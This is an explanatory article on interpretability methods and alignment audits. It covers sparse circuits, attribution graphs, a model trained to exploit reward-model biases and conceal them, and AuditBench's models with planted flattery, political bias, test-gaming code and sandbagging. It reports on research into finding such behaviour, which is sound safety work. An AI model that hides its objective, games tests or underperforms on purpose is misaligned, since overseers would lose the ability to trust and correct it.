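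A large weight can also mislead because another path cancels its effect. One latent is active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive inputs on the direct path come from positions in the text, which makes it look like a position detector. The attention path carries almost the opposite position signal, so the two add up to a nearly constant amount. The most effective direct weights are negative ones from other kinds of white space, which an analyst looking only for large positive weights would miss. In code, the attention path pushes the latent towards activation on both line breaks and other white space, and these negative weights keep it off on the other white space.

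### A model that stays dense

If interference weights were the only obstacle, removing them should leave a small set of connections that a person could read. Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on new text, which was 3.38 nats before any removal.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
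| 85% | 0.070 |

An increase of 0.011 nats means the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 1%, and an increase of 0.070 nats means it falls by about 7%. Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage. But removing 85% of the weights still leaves about 50 million, which is 17 times the number of parameters in the original model.

A better measure than effectiveness might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness. Some of these are probably noise, since a weight with no real effect is about equally likely to come out slightly positive or slightly negative. But when the researchers counted only weights whose confidence intervals excluded zero, the share was still in the tens of percent, which corresponds to tens of millions of weights in the whole model.

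Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4% of those weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, although removing many weights together could have effects that this sum doesn't capture. Keeping only that 2.4% would leave about 8 million weights, almost three times the original number of parameters. Harmful weights are also common, but in the sample their combined effect on the loss was only about a thirteenth as large as that of the helpful weights.

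Turner and colleagues suspect the answer is a better set of units. For example, if the model handles parts of speech as groups, a few connections between groups might replace thousands between individual tokens. Their transcoder also has several polysemantic latents, and the four attention heads are probably polysemantic as well. The example of "IN" and "utions" is convincing partly because it links two tokens without involving those latents or attention heads, so nobody had to find the right features first.

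### What a large weight tells an auditor

Suppose an auditor finds a large virtual weight from a latent for women's names to a latent that makes a model reject job applicants. The auditor can infer that the model has a direct path from the first latent to the second, so if the first becomes more active and everything else stays the same, the second receives a larger input. But the auditor can't infer that training produced this connection because it was useful, or that the connection affects any real decision.

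The next step is to check whether the two latents are ever active in the same application. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, earlier work by the same team found many virtual weights between latents that were never active together in millions of tokens. If the auditor's two latents are active together, the auditor can subtract the weight's contribution and see whether the decision changes. The auditor should also measure the total effect of women's names over all paths, since a second path may cancel the first. The lack of a large direct weight doesn't show that gender has no influence, because gender could affect the decision through other paths.

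As with a rarely active attention head, a low average score doesn't show that the weight is harmless. If only a secret phrase activates the source latent, and the phrase never appears in the text, the weight's effectiveness will be zero. Pruning by effectiveness would then remove the weight from the auditor's diagram but leave it in the model.

"Helpful" and "harmful" refer only to a weight's effect on how well the model predicts text, so a helpful weight can still be unsafe. A weight from "nurse" to "she", for example, would count as helpful if nurses are usually "she" in the training text, because it lowers the loss. An auditor looking for stereotypes should therefore expect to find them among the weights the filter keeps.

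Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter less for alignment than the weights that do useful work, but they aren't fully convinced that an auditor can safely ignore them. They also mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. For example, twenty accidental weights of 0.2 into the same target do little on ordinary text if their sources are never active together, but an attacker who found an input that activated all twenty sources at full strength would add 4 to the target.

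### Training with most weights at zero

Another way to reduce interference is to train a model with fewer connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small transformers that predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

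Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels (coordinates) of the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many channels would use up scarce connections, so training favors keeping it in one or two. The researchers could also widen the stream without adding nonzero weights, which leaves more room for separate concepts.

To find circuits, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct answer. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a component reads from or writes to a residual channel. They replaced the activation of every node outside the set with its average over the training data.

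One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first block of neurons, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the final position attends to the opening mark.
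3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the final position. A positive value promotes a double mark and a negative value promotes a single one.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it does the task almost perfectly. By comparison, each of the 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit contains many separate channels.

The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them. The other 32 may serve other purposes. Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on the full training data and found that only some have a single meaning there. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tests whether individual weights can be understood on the whole training distribution instead of on one task.

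A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. In a nested list that opens with two brackets, the average is 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.05 after 40, which is lower than the 0.1 for a flat list with one opening bracket after 10 tokens. The researchers therefore predicted that the complete model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made the model close a flat list with two brackets.

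### Smaller circuits at a high price

Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. However, a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks.

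For a given model size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. Even so, Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect this method to produce a frontier model. A post by a member of the team, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, says the method gives a straightforward guarantee against interference weights, but at a "terrible cost".

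That guarantee applies if each neuron and residual channel counts as a feature. If a node still represents two concepts, they share its connections, and an auditor faces the same problem as with the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some nodes serve several functions, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

An auditor usually has to examine a dense model that someone else trained. Gao and colleagues therefore trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. They suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow subject such as deception or refusal. So far they have shown the method working, at least partially,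 on two simple coding tasks.

### Circuits that the model does not use

A small circuit can do a task well without being the one the model uses. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer models on simple stories and repeated the search for circuits. In most comparisons, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. Many of the circuits looked easy to understand, but closer tests showed that some didn't match the original models.

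In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task. The circuit had to predict "when" after text such as "when rita went to the woods," and "is" if the name was male. No model would learn this rule from ordinary stories. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with accuracy above 95%. The sensible version, which predicts "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes.

A circuit found by deleting nodes can do something that the full model doesn't do. Suppose one node adds 3 to the logit of "is" after male names and another subtracts 3, so together they have no effect. A search that can delete any node may keep the first and remove the second, which creates a behaviour the original model never had. The result would look like a faithful circuit because it performs the task well with few nodes.

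Drori found other differences in circuits for sensible tasks. In the full model, one attention head attended strongly to the name when choosing a pronoun. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, but the circuit could still do the task because its remaining nodes were active almost only on names. Some nodes also changed their meaning. One responded positively to male names in the full model and negatively to female names in the circuit.

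The most worrying result for an auditor comes from sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the correct pronoun matches the gender of the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, so choosing the opposite of the second name's gender worked just as well. The original model can't have been relying on this opposite-gender rule, because it was right on 81% of sentences where both names had the same gender. But many of the searches found a circuit that used the rule, and different random seeds could produce circuits that behaved completely differently on same-gender sentences.

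Part of the problem comes from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each component uses it. If the stream has a length of 10 and the signal for the correct answer has a length of 1, rescaling the stream to length 1 shrinks the signal to 0.1. If a search deletes everything else in the stream, the signal keeps its length of 1. Drori prevented this by using the original model's scaling factors, which made the circuits much larger. The change improved the circuits' behaviour on same-gender sentences in one model but made it worse in another.

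These results don't prove that the OpenAI circuits are wrong. Drori replaced deleted nodes with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, and Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 extra nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues also tested their explanation of bracket counting on the complete model, where the mistakes it predicted could not have come from deleting nodes. That test is much better evidence than the size of the circuit. They also ablated the circuit's nodes and saw the task fail, which shows that the nodes matter but not that their labels describe their roles correctly. Drori concludes that the search method is flawed and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea.

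To avoid sparse training, an auditor might instead delete weights from an existing model. Zhang (2026) tested this on image classifiers in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, with safeguards against several of the problems that Drori found. Zhang required circuits to reproduce each model's own decisions, including its mistakes, limited the effect of normalisation, and compared circuits that matched their models equally well.

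Removing 70% or 90% of the weights made the remaining ones fall into more distinct groups, but it did not shrink the circuits for recognising particular classes, which contained about 15% of the nodes in the original model and slightly more in the pruned ones. The pruned models' circuits had 3 to 9 times fewer weights, but only because the whole model did, so counting weights would have been misleading. Sparse weights alone are therefore not enough to make circuits smaller. OpenAI's models were sparse for much of their training, which may be why their circuits were smaller, although the models also differed in size, task and method.

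### Splitting up the weights themselves

A stricter test would let an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant parts to ablate. In the example with +3 and −3, deleting both nodes has no effect, but an adversary could delete one and expose the other. Parameter decomposition builds this test into training. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used it on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They approximated each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

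W ≈ Σ uvᵀ

Each piece takes the dot product of the incoming activation with one vector, v, and outputs another vector, u, scaled by the result. The goal of training is that only a few pieces are needed at each position in a text and the others can be removed in any combination without changing the output. Unlike the latents of an SAE or transcoder, the pieces are parts of the model's own weights. A piece can also span several attention heads, which would help with behaviours that no single head carries out.

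The method produced 9,972 pieces in use, of which about 205 mattered at a typical position. Running the model with only the pieces that mattered raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the original model's loss after 12% of its training. Some decompositions also seemed to contain polysemantic pieces. A piece can have one function when the dot product with v is positive and an unrelated function when it is negative. The pieces still pass information through the residual stream, so Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between them.

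The decomposition withstood weak attacks but not strong ones. An adversary with 20 steps to search for the most damaging ablations moved the model's output by a KL divergence of 0.83, and one with 160 steps moved it by 25. Bushnaq and colleagues note that complete resistance isn't necessarily desirable, and a powerful adversary may be able to break even a correct explanation by exploiting noise. But an auditor can't yet use such a decomposition to certify that the roughly 9,800 other pieces have no influence on a given output.

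## Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew which bias or behaviour they were looking for, but an auditor examining a new model may not. Anthropic researchers tested this harder situation in a study published in March 2025. They trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret, then challenged four teams to find the objective, and three succeeded. Tools for examining a model's internals have since helped AI agents find the objective in the same test. On a larger and more varied set of test models, these tools helped less than well-designed prompting.

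### A model that pleases a flawed grader

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. If the reward model mistakenly favors some feature of an answer, the chatbot can earn higher scores by including that feature. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a model whose general objective is to exploit such mistakes.

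*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) summarises the training. The model was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models. According to these documents, reward models favour recipes that include chocolate and poems followed by a rhyme about the task. Further training, with demonstrations and rewards, taught the model to act on some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them, so it did not reveal its motives when asked.

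Nobody trained the model to add a rhyme about the task, but it did so more often as training on the other biases continued. It also became more likely to act on new biases introduced in a prompt. Neither change would have occurred if the model had only memorised a few habits.

The secrecy training covered only the model's replies as an assistant, so auditors could get around it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two techniques from the 2025 study. In one, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of a reply. In the other, the model continues raw text without any chat format. Neither technique needs access to the model's activations, so a team's success in this game isn't in itself evidence that SAEs or circuit analysis help.

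Four teams are too few to compare methods, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the audit. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Extra attempts alone could explain a gain of this size, since at 13% each, four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time, though an auditor would still have to recognise which run was right.

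Bricken and colleagues found that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. In one run, the agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often, then checked and confirmed this. An ambiguous latent does limited harm when auditors use it only to choose what to test, because a wrong label just wastes a test. Ablating a mislabelled latent, however, could damage an unrelated ability.

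Searching the training data was unusually informative because it contained descriptions of the biases the model was exploiting. An outside auditor may not have the developer's data, and if a model learned to exploit its reward model through trial and error, the data might not contain such descriptions. Bricken and colleagues also warn that their agent's success rate may be unrepresentative because they developed the agent on the same game they used to test it.

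### How to build an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues investigated how the hidden objective affects the model's answers. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps that lead to one output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build them:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the model's neurons with a large dictionary of latents. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the neuron block there and in every later layer.
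2. Run the original model on the prompt and record where the transcoder's output differs from that of the neurons. Add these differences back as "error nodes", so that the final output is exactly the original model's.
3. Hold the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their values for this prompt. The direct effect of one latent on another is then a simple multiplication.
4. Draw an edge from each active latent to each later one that it affects, and remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
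5. Label the remaining latents and group those with similar roles.
6. Suppress or strengthen these groups in the original model to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The edge from a source latent s to a target latent t has the strength

Aₛₜ = aₛwₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of the source and wₛₜ is the virtual weight between the two on this prompt, including paths through the attention heads.

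To decide what to remove, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. They then calculate each node's influence by adding up the strengths of all its direct and indirect paths to the output. If the output gets 60% of its input from latent X and 40% from latent Y, and X gets half of its input from Y, then Y's influence is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Removing the least influential nodes typically makes the graph about ten times smaller while reducing the behaviour it explains by 20%.

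### Grouping ambiguous latents by hand

The latents in these graphs can still be polysemantic. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", they put several polysemantic latents into the group for Michael Jordan. One of them activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name. They include a polysemantic latent in a group if one of its meanings is relevant to the prompt. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed.

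This is reasonable for explaining a single output, because the "synergy" meaning is irrelevant to a prompt about basketball. But the group's label applies only to that prompt. An auditor who used the group to monitor for Michael Jordan would get false alarms from business writing, and one who ablated it might also change how the model handles "synergy".

Grouping latents also compensates for splitting, where several latents divide one meaning among them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Auditing therefore requires human judgement both to ignore the irrelevant meanings of some latents and to combine others that share a meaning.

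An analyst could easily adjust that judgement to fit the result. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by labelling and grouping the latents before measuring the effects of suppressing them. This kept them from regrouping latents after a failed test, though it doesn't show that another analyst would have chosen the same groups.

### The objective inside the model

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents on the model with the hidden objective. In ordinary documents, one latent was active almost only in passages about the fictional study or the biases that study described. But when the researchers presented 100 short questions and statements as conversations between a human and an assistant, the latent was active in all 100. Without the conversation format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem, which relates to one of the biases.

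They also found five other latents that seemed related to the biases, although the texts that activated them most strongly were harder to interpret. The five were active in 100%, 19%, 68%, 92% and 100% of the conversations, but in at most 3% of the same texts without the format.

A latent that responds both to a fictional study and to any conversation looks polysemantic. But Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training tied the idea of reward-model biases to the assistant character, so the model represents these biases whenever it plays that role. The transcoder's training data supports this conclusion, because it contained no conversations that could have led the transcoder to merge a latent for the conversation format with one for the biases. The latent's response to conversations must therefore come from the model's own activations. Those activations could still overlap with the direction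 for the biases by accident, so the researchers also needed to test what the latents do.

They suppressed the bias-related latents in three situations:

- After a one-line poem, the probability of an added rhyme about the task fell from about 48% to 12%.
- After a list of law schools, the model had told users to call the emergency services in 42% of 50 completions and to vote in 56%. These shares fell to 6% and 0%.
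- When the model had to name the best ingredient for a soup in one word, its answer changed from "chocolate" to "vegetables".

These results are good evidence that the latents affect the biased behaviour. They don't show how much the latents normally contribute, because suppression in this method usually sets each latent to a negative multiple of its original activation, instead of ablating it by setting it to zero. If the multiple was −1 and the latents' effect on the log-odds of the added rhyme was proportional to their activation, ablation would have changed the log-odds by only half as much. The probability of the added rhyme would then have fallen from 48% to about 26%.

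Suppressing latents that are active in every conversation might also disrupt the assistant's behaviour in general. An auditor could check this by measuring the effect on answers unrelated to the biases. The auditor could also test the model after it has been trained on the documents but before it has been trained to act on them. If the latents were already active in every conversation at that stage, the later training on biased behaviour couldn't be the cause.

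In the soup example, the path through the bias latents was weak. Latents for herbs and other ingredients promoted "chocolate" more strongly, even though they were unrelated to chocolate in other texts. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the model had learned a direct habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes as well as the general objective. Deleting the objective might therefore leave the habit in place, and an auditor who found only the habit might mistake it for an isolated quirk.

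The researchers knew the objective before they began, so this was not a blind audit. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that an auditor who doesn't know the objective could inspect the latents that are active whenever the model acts as the assistant. Many of these would probably concern harmless things such as politeness and formatting. The auditor would also need a transcoder that has learned a latent for the objective. Lindsey and colleagues made such a latent more likely by including the documents about the fictional study in their transcoder's training data.

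### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Trying more prompts may not help much. If a hidden mechanism depends on something the method can't represent, the graph for every prompt will miss it for the same reason. If each prompt instead had an independent 25% chance of revealing the mechanism, five prompts would give a 76% chance of finding it.

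Error nodes are one source of such failures. They affect other nodes, but the graph doesn't show where they come from or what they represent. Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of the influence in a graph comes from latents instead of error nodes. A transcoder with 10 million latents on a smaller model scored 0.80 on a measure that gives credit for partial explanations and 0.61 on a stricter one.

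These are averages over ordinary text, and the results can be much worse on unusual prompts. In one example, a user asks for password-stealing software in scrambled letters and Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace how the model recognised the request as harmful. Auditors often use strange prompts to provoke hidden behaviour, and transcoders are likely to have the largest errors on those prompts.

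The original method also treats attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the option labelled B but couldn't show why the model attended to that option instead of the others. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues introduced a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between latents and add this information to the graphs, which addresses a major part of the problem.

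Graphs normally show only active latents, so they can miss a mechanism that works by keeping a latent inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question, and latents for familiar people suppress them. A hidden objective could similarly suppress a latent that would otherwise make the model disclose a conflict of interest. The auditor would see nothing unusual in the graph unless they compared it with the graph for another prompt where that latent was active.

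### Right answers by the wrong mechanism

A transcoder can reproduce a model's outputs by a different method from the one the model uses. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, created an example with a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this network. On random lists, the transcoder learned the correct solution, with one latent for each number's positive values and another for its negative values. Olah then made 5% of the training examples the same list, in which the first three numbers were 1 and the rest were 0. The transcoder learned an extra latent that detected this particular list and produced the whole answer at once.

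The network processes the repeated list like any other list. The transcoder memorised it because its training rewards sparsity, and memorising the list needs only one active latent, while the correct method needs three.

A small change to the input shows how the memorising latent differs from the network. Suppose the latent has strength ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds that amount to each of the first three outputs. When all three inputs are 1, the latent correctly gives 1 for each output. If the third input falls to 0.9, the network's outputs are 1, 1 and 0.9, but the latent gives 0.9 for all three. An analyst who studied only the repeated list would wrongly conclude that each output depends on all three inputs.

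Olah proposes training the transcoder to match both the outputs and the Jacobian, which is the table of how the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. In the toy example, this removed the memorising latent, but some other latents remained slightly distorted.

Polysemantic neurons make this remedy harder to apply. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other features, input changes unrelated to that feature will affect those neurons too. Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large response for the active feature and nine small ones for other things the neurons help represent. A transcoder that matched all ten responses would copy the interference along with the mechanism. The match therefore shouldn't be perfect, and nobody can yet say how large a mismatch should worry an auditor. Olah describes the work as very preliminary.

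Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a model's circuits because their latents can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a small logical network with a known mechanism. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections that gave the same results. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. Shorter paths are easier to read, but some may leave out steps the model takes.

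If the graph leaves out a step, it could hide the objective. Suppose a model gets a request for a poem, represents what a reward model would score highly, and therefore adds a rhyme about the task. A transcoder might connect the request directly to the rhyme. The graph would then omit the motive, and the rhyme would look like a harmless habit.

Experiments on the original model offer some protection. If suppressing the bias latents changes what the model writes, their directions must affect its output in some way. But when Ameisen and colleagues intervene, they hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on latents before that layer are bound to agree with the graph and can't test it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

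### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench tests auditing tools on 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each model, a version of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, some favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some write code that passes only the given tests. The researchers trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and the other half on documents that describe it.

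They then trained the models not to confess. One method used only examples of good replies, and a stricter one also penalised confessions. Each behaviour therefore appears in four models.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. This standard is lenient, because a real auditor who made ten accusations, nine of them false, would not be very useful. The table gives Sheshadri and colleagues' results for all the models together.

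| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing how a reply begins, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes a varied set of prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the prompting tools were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two thirds of the runs that offered the text-continuation tool, the agent never called it.

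Honesty steering is one of five internal tools, along with a second kind of steering, an SAE, the logit lens (which turns a middle layer's activations into predicted words) and activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations). On models that were trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, the five tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter secrecy training, they made the agent slightly worse. The SAE and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

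The SAE did help in one case. Some of the models express scepticism when a user discusses specific laws on AI. In the version trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone and 8 of 16 with the SAE. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and two of the prompting tools with a helper succeeded in 15.

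### Polysemanticity or something else?

Some of these failures had little to do with unclear latents. In a model that writes code to pass only the given tests, the SAE found a latent for the input and output formats of programming problems. This clue was relevant and its label was understandable. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking whether the model's solutions worked beyond those tests, a mistake that a better dictionary would not have fixed.

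The tool's design may explain other failures. It recorded latents on 50 generic prompts at a single layer, using an SAE that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had trained on the original Llama model. A behaviour that appears only in special situations might not be triggered by any of those prompts. For example, some models gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped the agent find this. The agent succeeded when the models had to write users' messages, because the models invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

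Ambiguity may also have contributed through the way the SAE tool's output was filtered. The tool listed the 50 most active latents at each token, and another language model discarded the tokens where these latents had no common theme, which Sheshadri and colleagues regard as probable noise. But in Lindsey and colleagues' model, the most important clue was a latent for reward-model biases that was active in conversations about unrelated subjects. The filter could discard such evidence. Without it, though, the agent would get a long list of unexplained latents, which is the problem the filter was meant to solve.

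On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and given the stricter secrecy training, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and the best did only 2.1 percentage points better. Most of these tools rely on prompts and don't require anyone to interpret a neuron or latent, so polysemanticity can't be the main reason they failed.

The comparison also depends on the test models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest kind of model and 22.2% with the hardest. The easiest kind was trained on documents about its own behaviour, like the model in the 2025 audit. This may partly explain why internal tools were so useful in that audit, since a model trained on descriptions of its objective is more likely to have a single concept for it. An objective that emerged from ordinary training might be spread over many features. Sheshadri and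 colleagues add that narrow training like theirs changes a small, interpretable part of a model, which could make all their models unrealistically easy to audit.

A further experiment could separate these causes by running the SAE on prompts known to trigger each behaviour, then giving the agent the latents that respond. If the agent succeeded, the original failure came from the choice of prompts. If relevant latents were active but the agent still failed, the problem would be its reasoning. If no latent responded but a linear probe could detect the behaviour in the same activations, the problem would be the dictionary, and only this result would count against SAE latents as units of analysis.

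### False confidence

An auditor who finds no hidden objective may give false assurance to everyone who relies on the audit. Barez and colleagues consider this the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability. Their earlier warning about partial coverage applies to any search that misses part of a model. They add that tools such as transcoders create a second gap, because the auditor examines a substitute for the model. The original model might have a circuit for deception that the substitute lacks.

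More thorough analysis reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Barez and colleagues describe three studies of small networks trained on group operations, which generalize addition. Researchers proposed one explanation in 2023, others called it incomplete and offered an alternative in 2024, and a third study in 2025 found both incomplete. These networks were far simpler than a chatbot, and the researchers knew exactly what task each network performed.

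Lindsey and colleagues largely agree. They say their method could easily miss an important computation, and that finding no problem would be only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. For example, if 10% of models have a hidden objective, and an internal method finds it in a quarter of those models with no false alarms, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden objective only from 10% to 7.7%.

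An audit can combine several methods. Barez and colleagues recommend mechanistic interpretability as one part of a larger safety strategy. They suggest behavioural tests, probes and automated auditing agents for finding problems before release. They list circuit discovery for the narrower purpose of checking whether a model's written reasoning matches its computation.

Anthropic took a mixed approach when it audited Claude Opus 4 before the model's release in 2025. Bricken and colleagues report that their investigator agent, which has interpretability tools, found notable behaviours. A second agent looked for problems by holding hundreds of conversations with the model, and it also found behaviours that Anthropic described in the system card, the report that accompanies a release. In a separate test, this second agent had found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the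 many transcripts it flagged.

Behavioural tests can also miss problems. Sheshadri and colleagues cite *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), in which auditors without access to the models' internals couldn't reliably identify models that deliberately underperformed. If a model behaves well during a test, its activations may still contain evidence of its objective, so an internal method could find evidence that more conversations would not.

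How much the internal method adds to a behavioural audit depends on whether the two miss different models. Suppose a behavioural audit that detects half of all hidden objectives finds none in a model. The probability that the model has one falls from 10% to 5.3%. If the internal method also finds none, the probability falls to 4.0%, provided the two methods fail independently. But if the internal method detects only objectives that the behavioural audit would also have detected, the probability stays at 5.3%. Some AuditBench models resisted both kinds of tool, which suggests that the failures are not fully independent.
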